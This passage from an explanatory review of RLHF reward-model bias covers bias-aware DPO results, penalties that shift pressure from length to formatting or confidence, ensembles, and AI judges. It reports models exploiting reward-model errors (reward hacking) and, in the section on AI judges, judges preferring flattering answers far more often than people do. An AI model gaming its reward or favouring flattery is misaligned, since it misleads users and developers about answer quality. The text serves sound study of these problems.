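They then used the real votes in MultiPref. To test whether the tuned policy had absorbed a bias, they measured how accurately its implicit reward predicted new votes, and compared pairs that differed in the feature with pairs that did not. If a policy has learned to favour formatting, its predictions should be more accurate on pairs where only one answer is formatted. The table gives the difference in accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with one bias number shared by all annotators.

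| Declared feature | Model | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| Formatting | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Length | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.126 | 0.019 |
| Length | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.095 | 0.034 |

The formatting result is weaker than the fall from 0.066 to 0.004 suggests. For the larger model, the figure only halved, with a margin of error of 0.033. Ordinary DPO had also barely changed how often either model used formatting, so there was no increase for BA-DPO to prevent. Length is the better test of behaviour because DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in the small model and 68 tokens longer in the large one. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase.

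Giving each annotator a separate bias term changed little, so developers who never recorded who voted lose little by omitting it. Methods designed for disagreement between annotators did much worse. Group-DRO, which concentrates training on the groups whose votes the model fits worst, removed only 4–18% of the increase in the favoured names, because giving more weight to one group doesn't remove a preference that every group shares.

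### Where the pressure goes

Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO, an older variant of DPO with a built-in length penalty. With the penalty at its published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the base policy's, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Optimisation had shifted from length to formatting. This setting was extreme and ruined the answers, but Shinoda and colleagues found a similar shift. When they applied either of two existing length corrections to GRM, Gemma 2's answers got shorter, but its exclamation marks rose from 0.50 per answer to more than 0.60.

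An invented example shows how this could happen with a phrase. Suppose the base policy opens 1% of its answers with "delve into", 1% with "dive into" and the rest with "look at", and the pool's reward adds 0.306 for either of the first two phrases. At β = 10, tuning raises each of them to 15%. A penalty of 0.306 on "delve into" cuts it to 0.8%, but "dive into" rises to 18% because it replaces "delve into" in some answers. If the developer then tunes harder, until the policy is as far from the base policy as it was without the penalty, "dive into" reaches 25%. Something like this may explain why models keep acquiring new verbal habits as developers suppress the old ones.

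Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a more serious case, from reinforcement learning, in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with and without a length penalty, four times at each setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open quiz questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice exam did not change. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor quiz accuracy.

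They interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence, which is plausible because reward models tend to penalise hedging. But the length penalty may have caused some of the damage directly, because a model can shorten its answers by dropping hedges, and shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

#### Tests that miss the problem

Most developers would not notice a failed correction, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it or gone too far, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They describe four base policies for which the same correction gets identical test results. Tuning then works well for one and badly for others, because each policy produces answers that were not in the test.

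Huang and colleagues' length correction is designed to remove the relationship between reward and length across all prompts together, and it cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But tuning involves choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within AlpacaEval prompts, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

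Lamparth and colleagues recommend tuning at least two different base policies with the corrected reward, or running best-of-N on them, and then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 improved quality but lacked adequate measurements of other features, and the remaining 13 had no measurements of the quality of the resulting answers.

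### Biases nobody has named

Nearly all of these methods require someone to name the feature and decide that it isn't part of quality. This is easy for an exclamation mark, but harder for jargon, which may be padding to one reader and precision to another, or for lists, which can make instructions easier to follow. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative and say it should involve the people affected. When they declared only one of their two planted biases, BA-DPO removed only part of it and left the other in the policy.

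A few methods may reduce biases that nobody specified. The best evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who trained a reward model on randomised race prefixes and tested it on gender prefixes, then did the reverse. The untreated bias shrank considerably, though less than when they treated it directly. However, both kinds of prefix are short sentences beginning "I am", so the model may simply have learned to ignore such openings. These results therefore give little reason to expect that a model trained to ignore "delve" would also ignore bold text, though it might ignore "dive".

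Shinoda and colleagues suggest that suppressing neurons for their five features also reduced the unnecessary use of lists. They rely on example answers to one prompt, "Who is Larry Page?". The list disappeared from Llama 3's answer, but Gemma 2's corrected answer still contains two lists.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, make the broadest claim. They treat reward as a resource that training should share out evenly, and call their method "bias-agnostic". For each pair $i$ in the data, let $a_i$ be the winner's reward minus the loser's. Besides the usual loss, training takes account of a fairness measure such as

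$$F = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

which is largest when every winner leads its loser by the same amount. On Anthropic's public preference data, an ordinary reward model gave helpfulness and harmlessness examples visibly different ranges of scores. The fairer models brought the two ranges closer together without a significant loss of accuracy.

This probably would not help with an overused word. If answers differ only in "delve", every $a_i$ is either plus or minus the word's reward gap. Changing the size of the gap multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so $F$ is the same for a gap of 0.306 as for one of 0.001 and gives the reward model no incentive to shrink the gap. The evidence about score ranges is also less relevant than it looks, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect tuning.

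Developers can look more directly for words they haven't already named by counting every word in the tuned policy's answers and comparing the counts with the base policy's, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama. This would reveal "dive" as readily as "delve", but it would miss habits that don't show up in individual words, such as unjustified confidence.

### Tuning less

Lowering the optimisation pressure restrains every bias, including those nobody has identified. It also weakens the improvements the developer wants, though not to the same degree. Suppose half of the base policy's answers get a date right, and a correct date adds 1 to the reward while using the word "delve" adds 0.306.

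| β | Answers with the correct date | Answers with "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 18% |

Going from β = 5 to β = 10 raises accuracy by less than one percentage point but makes the word four times as common. Gentle tuning works well here because the wanted feature has a much larger reward gap than the unwanted one. If a useful feature, such as a slightly clearer explanation, also had a gap of 0.3, the developer would lose most of that improvement too. Any amount of tuning still makes the word more common, although the target population's preferences would have made it rarer.

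Early stopping means halting training when quality stops improving, so it depends on who judges the quality. At β = 10, the annotator pool would prefer the tuned model's answer to the base policy's 51.3% of the time if only the word had changed, and this figure keeps rising with further tuning. Checks by the same pool would therefore never give the developer a reason to stop. The target population's votes would not either, because they would still be almost evenly split at that point. A limit on how often the model may use any word, measured over thousands of answers, would trigger much sooner. Lamparth and colleagues mention a stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues that has a mathematical guarantee but requires a known bound on the reward's error. For a sampling gap, the developer would need to know how far the pool's preferences are from the target population's.

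#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that each score the same answer. The developer uses their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, because a policy that exploits an accidental error in one model gains little if the others don't share it.

The reward models in an ensemble all reproduce the pool's preferences if they were all trained on its votes. Suppose five reward models estimate the word's gap as 0.306, each with an independent error of about 0.1. Averaging them cuts the error to about 0.045 but leaves the gap at 0.306. Using the lowest of the five scores typically reduces the gap to about 0.19, so at β = 10 the word appears in about 6% of answers instead of 18%. This reduction comes entirely from the models' errors, so with more votes from the same pool, their estimates differ less and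 the gap returns to 0.306.

Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because policies still exploit errors that all the members share. Fein and colleagues write that an ensemble also can't be used to remove one specific feature. A developer could train each member on a different group's votes, so that the members disagree about the word. Taking the lowest score would then work much like MaxMin-RLHF and have the same problem of where to set each group's zero point.

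### AI judges and written principles

Developers can also replace the annotators with a language model, which picks the better answer by its own judgment or by written principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach because they attribute sycophancy to people's preferences. Outsiders can also read and dispute written principles, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of forty contractors.

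The measured biases of AI judges are less encouraging. On the test pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed markedly from people on length and vagueness. A developer who had switched to these judges to avoid sycophancy would probably have got more of it. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures may have changed.

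An AI judge can also turn a mild preference into an extreme one. The annotator pool chooses the response with "delve" in 57.6% of otherwise identical pairs, but a judge that slightly favours the word and gives the same verdict every time may choose it in all of them. The reward for "delve" would then keep growing until training ends, as with the unanimous pairs for bold text. Using several different judges would help only if their preferences differed, which they may not, because many language models are trained on similar data and on one another's answers.

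Written principles constrain the judge only on the points they mention. "Prefer plain language" might stop the judge from favouring "delve", but someone would have to notice that problem before writing the principle. The judge relies on its learned preferences for everything else, and these may include the preferences of the annotators who voted during its training.

A developer who uses both people and an AI judge could at least measure how their preferences differ. BA-DPO would treat the judge as one more annotator with its own bias number. If the judge voted on some of the same pairs as the people, the developer could learn how much more it favours jargon than the people do, but not how much jargon the model's users want.
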